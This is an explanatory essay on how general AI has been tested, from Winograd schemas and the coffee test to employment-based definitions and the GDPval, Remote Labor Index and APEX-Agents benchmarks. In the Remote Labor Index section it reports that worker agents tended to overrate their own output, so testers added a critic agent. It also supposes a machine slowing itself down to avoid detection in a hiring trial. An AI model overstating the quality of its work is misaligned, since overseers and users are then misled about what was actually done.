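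Because the paired sentences differ by only a word or two, a simple rule such as choosing the nearest noun is right exactly half the time. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by counting which words usually appear together. They reasoned that a program would then need everyday knowledge to do well, such as how an object's size affects whether it fits in a container.

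At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives 57.1% as the first score above chance, in 2018. By November 2019 the best score was 90.1%. The successful programs were language models trained on enormous amounts of text and then on similar pronoun problems. They had not been given a separate store of common-sense knowledge, and they still made obvious mistakes on other tasks. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas does not show that a system can reason with common sense, let alone that it is intelligent.

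### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In July 2007, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a home it had not seen before. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into a test in 2012. In the version MIRI quotes, the robot must enter an average American house, find the coffee machine and the coffee, and work out what the buttons do. The Foresight Institute treats it as a test of whether a robot can use tools in any randomly chosen home. A vending machine can make coffee, so the difficulty lies in doing it in an unfamiliar house.

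Robots have recently come much closer. *Meet the Coffee-Making Robot That Learns and Adapts in Real Time* (SciTechDaily, March 2025) describes a robot arm at the University of Edinburgh that found a mug in unfamiliar drawers and made coffee. TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, making an espresso in a Californian kitchen. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 5 December 2026) reports on a single-take video of a humanoid cooking a burger and tidying up, which the company had sped up to four times normal speed. However, success in one kitchen doesn't show that a robot could manage in any kitchen.

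The roboticist Benjie Holson found how hard it is to judge what a household task requires. In September 2025 he published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including spreading peanut butter and opening a door with a key. He expected the hardest to take a year or more and thought several would need a sense of touch. Within months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the challenges using only cameras, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. A camera near the robot's fingers can show how far a knife presses into the bread, which roughly indicates the force.

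To train such a robot, a person guides it through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns from the recordings. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train a robot. Holson warns that a robot trained this way might fail if the table, lighting or sock changes, and that each step towards handling more situations seems to need about ten times as much data. Even so, he has cut his estimate for useful home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

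In *The robot coffee test*, Gunz (2026) cites a median expert prediction of 2034 for a strict version of the test, in which a robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar homes without a mistake. He does not name the experts, and Holson's experience is a good reason not to rely heavily on the date.

A robot that passes the coffee test may well be good at other housework too. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts with a model trained on broad data, instead of training a new one for each task. But most intellectual work isn't housework, so passing would be limited evidence of general AI as defined here. Failing would be even weaker evidence against it, because an AI could do nearly all office work without being able to control a pair of hands.

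### A robot at university

Goertzel also proposed the robot college student test in 2012. He would accept that general AI exists once a robot can enrol at a human university, take classes as people do and earn a degree. Earning a degree takes people years of learning unfamiliar material, managing deadlines and working with others. No robot is known to have passed the test.

Current language models can write essays and answer many exam questions, but a model could earn excellent marks without learning anything at university. Universities assume that students learn most of the material during the course, whereas a model may have already learned it from textbooks. To test what Goertzel had in mind, examiners would need courses with material newer than the model's training data, or some other evidence that the model had improved during its studies. An online degree would also omit the physical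 and social parts of his test.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus has tried to avoid the weakness of a single test by listing several. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk over his statements about AGI. The bet Marcus did make was with Miles Brundage, on 30 December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000.

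Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and learning a new video game. Two require expert work, namely writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also ruled out using ten completely separate systems, which makes it harder to win with a collection of narrow programs.

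Brundage can reach eight tasks only if AI completes at least two of the four hardest. He could therefore lose even if an AI matched a competent adult, a good lawyer and a good programmer, so his loss would be poor evidence that general AI has not arrived.

The bet is still open. In January 2025, soon after it began, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Since that forecast, GPT-6 Astra has learned nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, and OpenAI has used it to put a major proof into a form that can be checked. Both results are directly relevant to tasks in the bet, but the judges may want broader evidence, such as success with 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics.

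### Did the critics move the bar?

The people who proposed these tests usually reasoned that only a general system could do the task, because a person would need many abilities to do it. They seldom overlooked the possibility that this reasoning could fail. Allen Newell and his colleagues suggested in 1958 that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, but added that there might be a trick, as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg. MIRI recounts that they saw no sign of one. Chess programs later used such a method, as did the programs that solved Levesque's pronoun problems. Holson's tasks are another example, because cameras replaced the sense of touch.

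The imitation game is a less clear case. Goostman relied on a trick, but the language models that passed in 2025 could also discuss most of the subjects Turing had in mind. Segersven and Henttonen argue that critics who dismiss a pass as mimicry underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. A prediction in 2010 that a machine able to pass could also write essays, translate and program would have been largely right.

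Defenders of AI complain that critics call a task a sign of intelligence until a machine does it, and then demand something harder. This does happen. After the 2025 result, a reader responding to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted stricter conditions before anyone declared a pass. But many of the main objections came long before machines succeeded. Philosophers were arguing by the early 1980s that a machine could pass Turing's game through surface mimicry. Temtsin and colleagues had ethics approval for their stricter experiment in 2023 and first posted their paper in January 2025, two months before that result.

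Doubts about the Winograd test even more clearly predate any machine's success, since programs were still no better than chance when two researchers raised them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "clever tricks" for the pronouns without solving the problem of understanding. In 2012 another researcher asked the designers whether a program's success would be enough on its own to convince them that it was intelligent.

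Hofstadter was right that success would not require human-like understanding, but the winning method was much less narrow than he expected. Although the individual programs weren't general, larger language models trained in the same general way were soon writing, translating and programming. The pass was an early sign, already visible in 2019, of a major development in AI.

| Test | Proposed | Passed | What followed |
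|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | 1950 | 2025, in the standard three-person form | Passes in 15-minute games and in Finnish; researchers now see it as a test of humanlikeness |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 2010 | 2019 | Its designers rejected it as a test of common sense; similar but larger models became broadly capable |
| Coffee test | 2007 as a prediction, 2012 as a test | Open | Robots make coffee and cook in particular kitchens |
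| Robot college student | 2012 | Open | Language models can do much of the written work |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | 2024 | Open until the end of 2027 | Strong results on new games and checkable proofs |

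## Holding a job as the test

The hardest test on MIRI's list comes from Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI. In his 2005 AI Magazine article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he suggested replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". Programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs machines could perform acceptably.

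Nilsson printed 22 entries from an online job list to show what he meant. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the sample, which includes financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The full list had more than 1,500 jobs, according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008). He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

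No individual does all the jobs on Nilsson's list, though humans collectively do. A nurse who can't write software or repair a lawnmower would score less than one in a thousand, yet the nurse clearly has general intelligence and could learn many of the other jobs. MIRI concedes that the test is a bit unfair for this reason, but expects that a general AI could train itself in the necessary skills much faster than a person could. A very high score would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, while a low one might only mean that nobody had trained the system yet.

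Nilsson also counted jobs that machines could automate but had not taken over. He did so because many jobs simply disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggests testing this capability with a vocational exam for each occupation, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence. Like the DARPA races, such exams are too short to reveal rare failures.

### One system that can learn

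In a passage quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), Nilsson argued for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose systems that raise the score one job at a time. He would have started with a system that had few built-in abilities for its purpose, including the ability to improve through learning.

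Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. Before Watson could work in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and people would have had to score new data by hand. They compare this to performing brain surgery on an employee before every new kind of task.

Counting automated jobs doesn't distinguish a general system from a collection of specialized ones. Suppose one company builds 900 separate programs, each for a different job on a list of 1,500, and another company builds a single system that learns the same 900 jobs. Both score 60%. When a new occupation appears, the first company has to start another engineering project, while the second gives its system some manuals and a few weeks of feedback. To tell them apart, a tester has to record how much the developers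 built for each job, or choose some of the jobs after the developers have finished.

In his 2008 slides, Nilsson listed game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and expert judgement, and left open whether a large enough collection of such skills might "add up" to human-level AI. MIRI thinks a bundle of narrow programs would not, because it might be unable to solve unfamiliar problems or apply what it learned in one field to another.

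The order in which machines learn jobs can also mislead. One chart in Nilsson's slides shows AI getting younger over time, from a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005 and a 10-year-old human at some unknown date. A machine may do a specialist's job long before it can do what most children can, so the fraction of jobs automated could rise quite far without much gain in generality.

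Language models have made the distinction harder to apply. The same unmodified model can draft contracts, answer customers and write software, which is much closer to what Nilsson wanted than Watson was. But a company may still spend months building a scaffold (the software, tools and budget that let the model work as an agent) for a particular job. A tester would have to decide whether building the scaffold is more like training a new employee or reprogramming Watson.

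### Later versions

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This raises Nilsson's standard from acceptable work to work better than a human's, but it requires only most of the work instead of all of it. It also adds autonomy, so an AI that needs constant supervision would not qualify. The Charter gives no way of calculating "most". Because it refers to "systems", a large collection of narrow programs could arguably satisfy the definition, which Nilsson wanted to avoid.

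Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" on *Lenny's Podcast* in 2025. A company takes on a worker for one to three months without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the company would hire the worker and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. Mann sets the threshold for a fundamental economic shift at machines passing for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. According to Lenny's Newsletter, which publishes the podcast, he expects this in 2027 or 2028.

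A trial lasting months gives the employer time to notice unreliable work, missed deadlines and forgotten instructions, which a short exam would not reveal. Keeping the worker's identity secret also stops the employer from marking a machine down out of prejudice. But secrecy brings back a problem with the imitation game, because a machine that works a hundred times faster than any person would have to slow down to avoid discovery. Secrecy is also impossible in any job where people meet the worker.

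Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist well known for his online courses, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that the candidate doesn't know about beforehand. In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback throughout. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Ng wrote about holding such a competition, but it isn't clear that anyone has done so.

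Ng's version comes closest to testing Nilsson's educable system, because the candidate has to learn the job during the test. The task is also secret, which makes it hard for developers to prepare a special program. But Ng does not say how many jobs a candidate must try, and the number greatly affects how strong the evidence from a pass is. Suppose a general system can do 80% of remote jobs, a narrower one can do 30%, and the judge chooses jobs at random. Passing one job has a likelihood ratio of 80/30, or about 2.7, which would raise the judge's belief that the system is general from 20% to only 40%. The general system would pass five jobs in a row 33% of the time and the narrower one 0.24% of the time, so five passes have a likelihood ratio of about 135 and would raise the same 20% belief to 97%.

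Ng mainly wants to counter exaggerated claims, and he thinks it would be good if every current system failed his test. The test suits that purpose well, since the public would expect anything called AGI to be able to do a remote worker's job.

### A definition in dollars

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also originally used an employment test. The 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement used the Charter's definition almost word for word, but referred to a single "system".

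The later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a requirement of about $100 billion in profit. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes both conditions as necessary, so OpenAI's systems would have had to outperform people at most economically valuable work and earn that profit. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

The wording that Willison quotes from The Information requires only "the ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the $100 billion first. That removes much of the advantage of a financial test, because accountants can verify past profits but not an ability to make future ones.

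A highly capable system can also earn little profit. If four companies had equally general systems, competition could push prices down to little more than the cost of running them, and perhaps none of the companies would ever earn $100 billion.

The expert panel that the companies added in October 2025 was a sensible check, since OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. But the same agreement, announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025), made the declaration less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. Its rights to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended partly on the panel.

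In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed the last terms of their agreement that depended on OpenAI's technical progress. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. With billions of dollars at stake, the companies had tried a definition based on work, one based on profit and a panel of experts before choosing calendar dates.

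| Test | Standard of work | Amount of work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | Acceptable | All ordinary jobs, scored as a fraction | Included |
| OpenAI's Charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | Not excluded |
| Mann's economic Turing test | Good enough to be hired | Half of jobs, weighted by pay | Hard to test, because the employer must not see the worker |
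| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | As good as a skilled human | Whatever the judge chooses | Excluded |
| Reported 2023 contract | Better than humans, and able to earn about $100 billion | Most commercially valuable work | Not excluded |

### What to count

Calculating a score requires several choices that these definitions mostly leave open, and those choices can easily determine the result. For example, an economy might have 100 workers in four occupations.

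| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 40 | $25,000 | $1.0 million |
| Care workers | 30 | $30,000 | $0.9 million |
| Administrators | 20 | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| Programmers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |

Suppose an AI can do everything the administrators and programmers do, but nothing physical. It can replace 30 of the 100 workers, so it scores 30% by headcount. Those 30 workers earn $3.1 million of the $5 million total, so it scores 62% by pay. That passes Mann's threshold of half, even though the AI can't do 70 of the 100 jobs. If the test leaves out physical work, as Ng's does, the same AI scores 100%. A robot that could only clean would score 40% by headcount and 20% by pay.

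Counting tasks instead of jobs changes the score again. Suppose the AI can do only 90% of the tasks in each office occupation and the remaining 10% are essential. It can't hold either job, so its score in jobs is zero. If every task earns pay in proportion to the time it takes, the AI can still do tasks worth 56% of all pay. Someone could honestly report either figure. Benchmarks made from pieces of paid work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, also don't measure whether an AI can hold a job, because it may do many pieces of the job well and still be unable to do an essential one.

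Economists ran into this problem years before current AI. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) assessed whole occupations and estimated that about 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, used surveys of what individual workers did and put the figure at 9%. People with the same job title often do different things, and many workers in supposedly automatable occupations spent part of their time on tasks that were hard to automate.

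Frey and Osborne also found that low-paid jobs were much more likely to be at risk, so weighting their estimate by pay would have lowered it. For language models, weighting by pay would probably raise the estimate, since they are better at office work than at cleaning or care. It therefore matters especially now whether the test includes physical work. At least eight of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample are mainly manual, so an AI without a body could score at most 14 out of 22, or 64%. One of the eight is housekeeping cleaner, and fewer than one in 200 of these workers could telework in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Maids and housekeeping cleaners*.

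A tester must also decide whether to count what machines can do or what they already do. Waymo's cars can do a taxi driver's job in some American cities, but people still do nearly all of the country's driving. Nilsson counts what machines can do, which is better for judging ability because regulation, cost and habit can delay the use of a capable machine for years. Someone who wants to know whether the economy is changing has to count the work machines already do.

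Neither headcount nor pay measures generality very well. A job's pay depends on the abilities it demands, but also on how scarce its workers are, whether it requires a licence and how well the workers can bargain. Headcount gives great weight to a few very common jobs. For testing breadth, it seems better to weight each occupation equally in a large and varied list, as Nilsson did. Weighting by pay suits economic questions better, since total pay is roughly what employers could save.

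### The farming objection

Machines have taken over most human work once before. Around 1800, about three in four American workers farmed, and today fewer than one in fifty do. Fertiliser, better seed and imports explain part of the decline, but machines now do most of the ploughing, reaping and threshing. Farm machinery can therefore outperform humans at most of the work that was economically valuable in 1800, yet no one considers it generally intelligent.

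ParrotRobot (2025), a pseudonymous engineer on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to OpenAI's definition in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*. Crediting farm machines with half of all valuable work makes no sense, ParrotRobot argues, because they clearly don't produce half of what people value now. ParrotRobot proposes measuring AI's share of the work after the economy has adjusted. AI would count as AGI only if it still did more than half of the valuable work once people had moved into new jobs, so that most income went to AI and much less than half to human labour.

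A commenter called robo replied with a thought experiment. Someone in 1800 calls the year 2025, asks what share of the economy is mechanised farming, and learns that it is tiny. The caller hears the same about top hats and wrongly concludes that neither matters much. Mechanised farming made food so cheap that people spent their money on other things, so farm machinery looked unimportant because it had worked so well. In the same way, an AI that did every remote job for almost nothing might earn only a small share of income, while people paid each other for work that requires hands. Robo therefore prefers to measure AI against the economy as it is today.

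ParrotRobot answered that people living in that future would not say they had AGI, because machines still could not do most of what they saw people doing. Measuring against today's economy is also awkward because fifty years of ordinary software, written one program at a time, might automate half of the tasks people do now without AGI ever seeming to arrive.

Robo has the better measure of how much a technology will change people's lives, and ParrotRobot has the better measure of how much human work will remain, but neither measure shows whether a machine is general. Tractors pass by Robo's measure without being general, and a fully general AI could fail by ParrotRobot's if its work became cheap enough. Davis's point that new technology often transforms a process also applies. A combine harvester doesn't harvest grain the way a person with a scythe does, and its success shows almost nothing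 about what else machines can do.

Nilsson's requirement that the system be educable excludes the tractor much more directly, because nobody can teach a tractor to keep accounts. Mechanising agriculture took well over a century and required a different machine for almost every crop and operation, whereas a general system could move from one occupation to an unrelated one with instruction and practice. The share of work automated is therefore evidence of general ability only if it is reported with how many different occupations a single system learned, and how quickly.

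### How the wording changes forecasts

Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

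An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecasts for the two questions should therefore have been close together, but they were 69 years apart. A year earlier the same team had obtained 2060 and 2164, a gap of more than a century. The team did not know why the answers differed so much. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of all the responsibilities of a surgeon or a judge, while "task" suggests something small and well defined. The dates are now mainly of historical interest, because the forecasts were made before AI agents could do much useful work.

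The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a more recent panel a much more precise definition. A commercial AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is compared with people's performance in 2025 and must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This definition settles most of the choices above. Fixing the comparison at 2025 also keeps the standard from rising as professionals start to use better AI.

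Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of past predictions, expected it in 2047. Each group gave that assumption a median probability of 80%. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, their date for a 50% chance moves to roughly 2057 or 2058, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. This date is approximate because it combines median answers to separate questions.

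Also, panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that the system existed, rather than when it would arrive. Experts could take years to agree even after it arrived, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra shows.

There is some evidence that the panel was too cautious about the near future. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked partly about a benchmark from the research organisation METR. The benchmark measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the progress expected for the year. But an expert could consistently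 underestimate progress in software and still be right that AI will take decades to surpass leading professionals in every other office occupation.

Mann's date of 2027 or 2028 is about twenty years earlier than the panel's, partly because their definitions differ. Mann requires machines that employers would hire for half of all jobs, weighted by pay, while the panel requires machines that beat nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation. Both forecasts could be right if AI reached his threshold in 2028 and the panel's in 2050.

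## Benchmarks built from paid work

It takes months to find out whether an AI can hold a whole job, so researchers have mostly tested AI on separate pieces of paid work. Three benchmarks of this kind were in use by February 2026. The best models scored 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), so a reader could have concluded that AI could do most office work or almost none, depending on which benchmark they saw.

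### How the tests are built

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is designed to cover a wide range of office work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, for a total of 1,320, based on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work by the professional.

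*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The AI gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce a finished spreadsheet.

To score the AI, experts in the same occupation compare its work with the professional's without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. OpenAI did this for 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the AI's, since models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agreed with each other only 71%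 of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6%. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%. Experts preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, judged 14% to be ties and preferred the professional's work in 26%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each score 57% against the other, so 74% is above parity with the professional on these tasks.

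*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, mostly uses projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the website Upwork and paid them $41 on average for a sample of past work. They rejected unsuitable samples, added a few dozen projects from other sources and ended up with 240 projects. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half took 11.5 hours or less. Together the projects were worth about $144,000.

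Each RLI project comes with a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. In one example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wants an accurate floor plan, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The AI works from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements.

Human judges then open the AI's files alongside the professional's. They pass the AI's work only if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The judges agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly every project.

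The company Mercor based its APEX-Agents benchmark on three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer. Professionals wrote its 480 tasks, which take an expert about two hours each. In one task, the AI has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach are personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. It must find the relevant facts in a file system that also contains another client's documents and privacy laws from outside the EU. A language model then checks its answer against a rubric, a list of facts a correct answer should contain.

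| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 in 23 kinds of freelance work | 480 in three professions |
| Source | Experts, drawing on their own work | Mostly completed freelance projects | Experts, with revisions to make the tasks harder for AI |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video and audio | Written answers |
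| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files provided | Only relevant ones | Only relevant ones | Relevant and irrelevant ones |
| Who judges | Experts, against human work | Trained people, against human work | A language model, against a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

### Why the scores disagreed

Different kinds of output probably explain most of the gap between GDPval and the RLI. GDPval tasks usually end in a document or spreadsheet, which language models handle well. RLI projects usually end in something the client looks at or listens to, such as an animation or a piece of music, partly because the judges have to be able to assess the work in a web browser. Mazeika and colleagues therefore left out some work that AI might have done well, including back-end programming, which produces software that users never see directly.

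The available tools made these projects even harder. Brand and Burnham note that the RLI's Linux desktop could not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so models had to use less capable substitutes. Another RLI scaffold relied on Google's Veo 3 to generate videos, so even a good agent could not avoid Veo's inaccurate lettering. The earliest runs also had a one-hour time limit. The testers extended the limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%.

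Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for models. RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and its top score was still far below GDPval's. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that take people less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline in the RLI, where models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased.

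The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI model. Skilled professionals can transcribe music quickly, but the models couldn't do it. They could, however, finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's method of rating models by the length of the software tasks they can complete doesn't work for the Remote Labor Index (RLI), because a model that completes a 20-hour freelance project may be unable to do a two-hour one.

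APEX-Agents was difficult for other reasons. Its designers used language models during review to make the tasks harder, and the AI has to work out what is relevant in cluttered files. GDPval tasks are much tidier. To see how much this helped models, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The APEX-Agents scaffold may also have lowered scores, because many of its 79 tools were unfamiliar versions of ordinary Python software that the models could probably have used directly.

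Nobody has run the same tasks under all three procedures, so the effect of each difference on the scores is unknown. But the three scores are compatible, because the same model could plausibly write an excellent quote, overlook a legal detail in a cluttered file system and produce an unusable animation. None of the three percentages measures the share of office work that AI can do.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

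In February 2026, Brand and Burnham thought it reasonable to expect the RLI to take longer than the other two benchmarks to saturate. Over the next nine months, the best RLI score rose about tenfold. The table gives the main results, with each rate converted into a number of projects out of 240. Anthropic makes the Opus and Fable models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Manus is an independent agent product.

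| Reported by | System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
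| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Press reports in July, including Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, whereas the Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The earlier score corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 and the current one to 38 out of 240, so the testers presumably ran the remaining 22 projects later.

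The rise came partly from better models and partly from improved scaffolds and budgets. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent and added a tool for operating graphical programs. It supplied more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when needed. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and returned the work for revision until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The testers found this especially useful because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it.

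Testing an old model with the new scaffold and a new model with the old one would help separate these causes. The Center did not report such a comparison, but its July results offer some evidence. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had the same coding agent, applications and critic, so the scaffold can't explain why Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20. The budget might explain some of the difference, since Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50. However, Fable 5 was also more expensive to run, and the Center chose both limits so that relatively few projects would reach them. The model itself was therefore probably responsible for most of the difference. The rise from 10 projects with Opus 4.6 to 20 with Opus 4.8 is harder to explain because the model and the scaffold changed together.

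Patwardhan and colleagues measured the effect of better instructions more directly. They told GPT-5 to convert its GDPval documents into images and inspect them for formatting errors before submitting them. The share of runs in which it inspected its documents this way rose from 15% to 97%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, which is a useful gain but far too small to account for a rise like the RLI's.

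The largest jump came with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model scored 41.3% on the RLI, more than twice the score of Fable 5.1, according to the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the margin of error on a score near 41% is about six percentage points either way, too small for chance to explain the jump. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are only eight projects apart, so their order could easily be due to chance.

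Anthropic gives the details of its methods in a separate system card, so the table alone doesn't show whether the scaffold, budget or judging changed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The company describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D design, animation and video, the kinds of work that had kept RLI scores low. If weakness at visual work was the main obstacle, a model with better visual skills would plausibly improve on many projects at once.

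The automation rate also doesn't account for what the AI costs. Half of the RLI's projects were worth $200 or less, so an agent that cost close to $150 per project would save little on many of them. Mazeika and colleagues measure the savings separately, as autoflation. This is the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls when each is completed by the cheapest successful method, human or AI, instead of all being done by people. Suppose three projects are priced at $200, $600 and $1,200, and an AI can complete only the cheapest one, for $50. Its automation rate is 33%, but the total cost falls only from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5%.

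### The cost of checking

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an AI agent that inspects both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The testers set its passing threshold using four earlier models, which had a combined pass rate of 3.3% according to human judges. When they tried the AI judge on two newer models, its scores were two to three times as high as the human judges' scores. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when human judges gave 6.3%, and it gave Opus 4.8 18.8% when they gave 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

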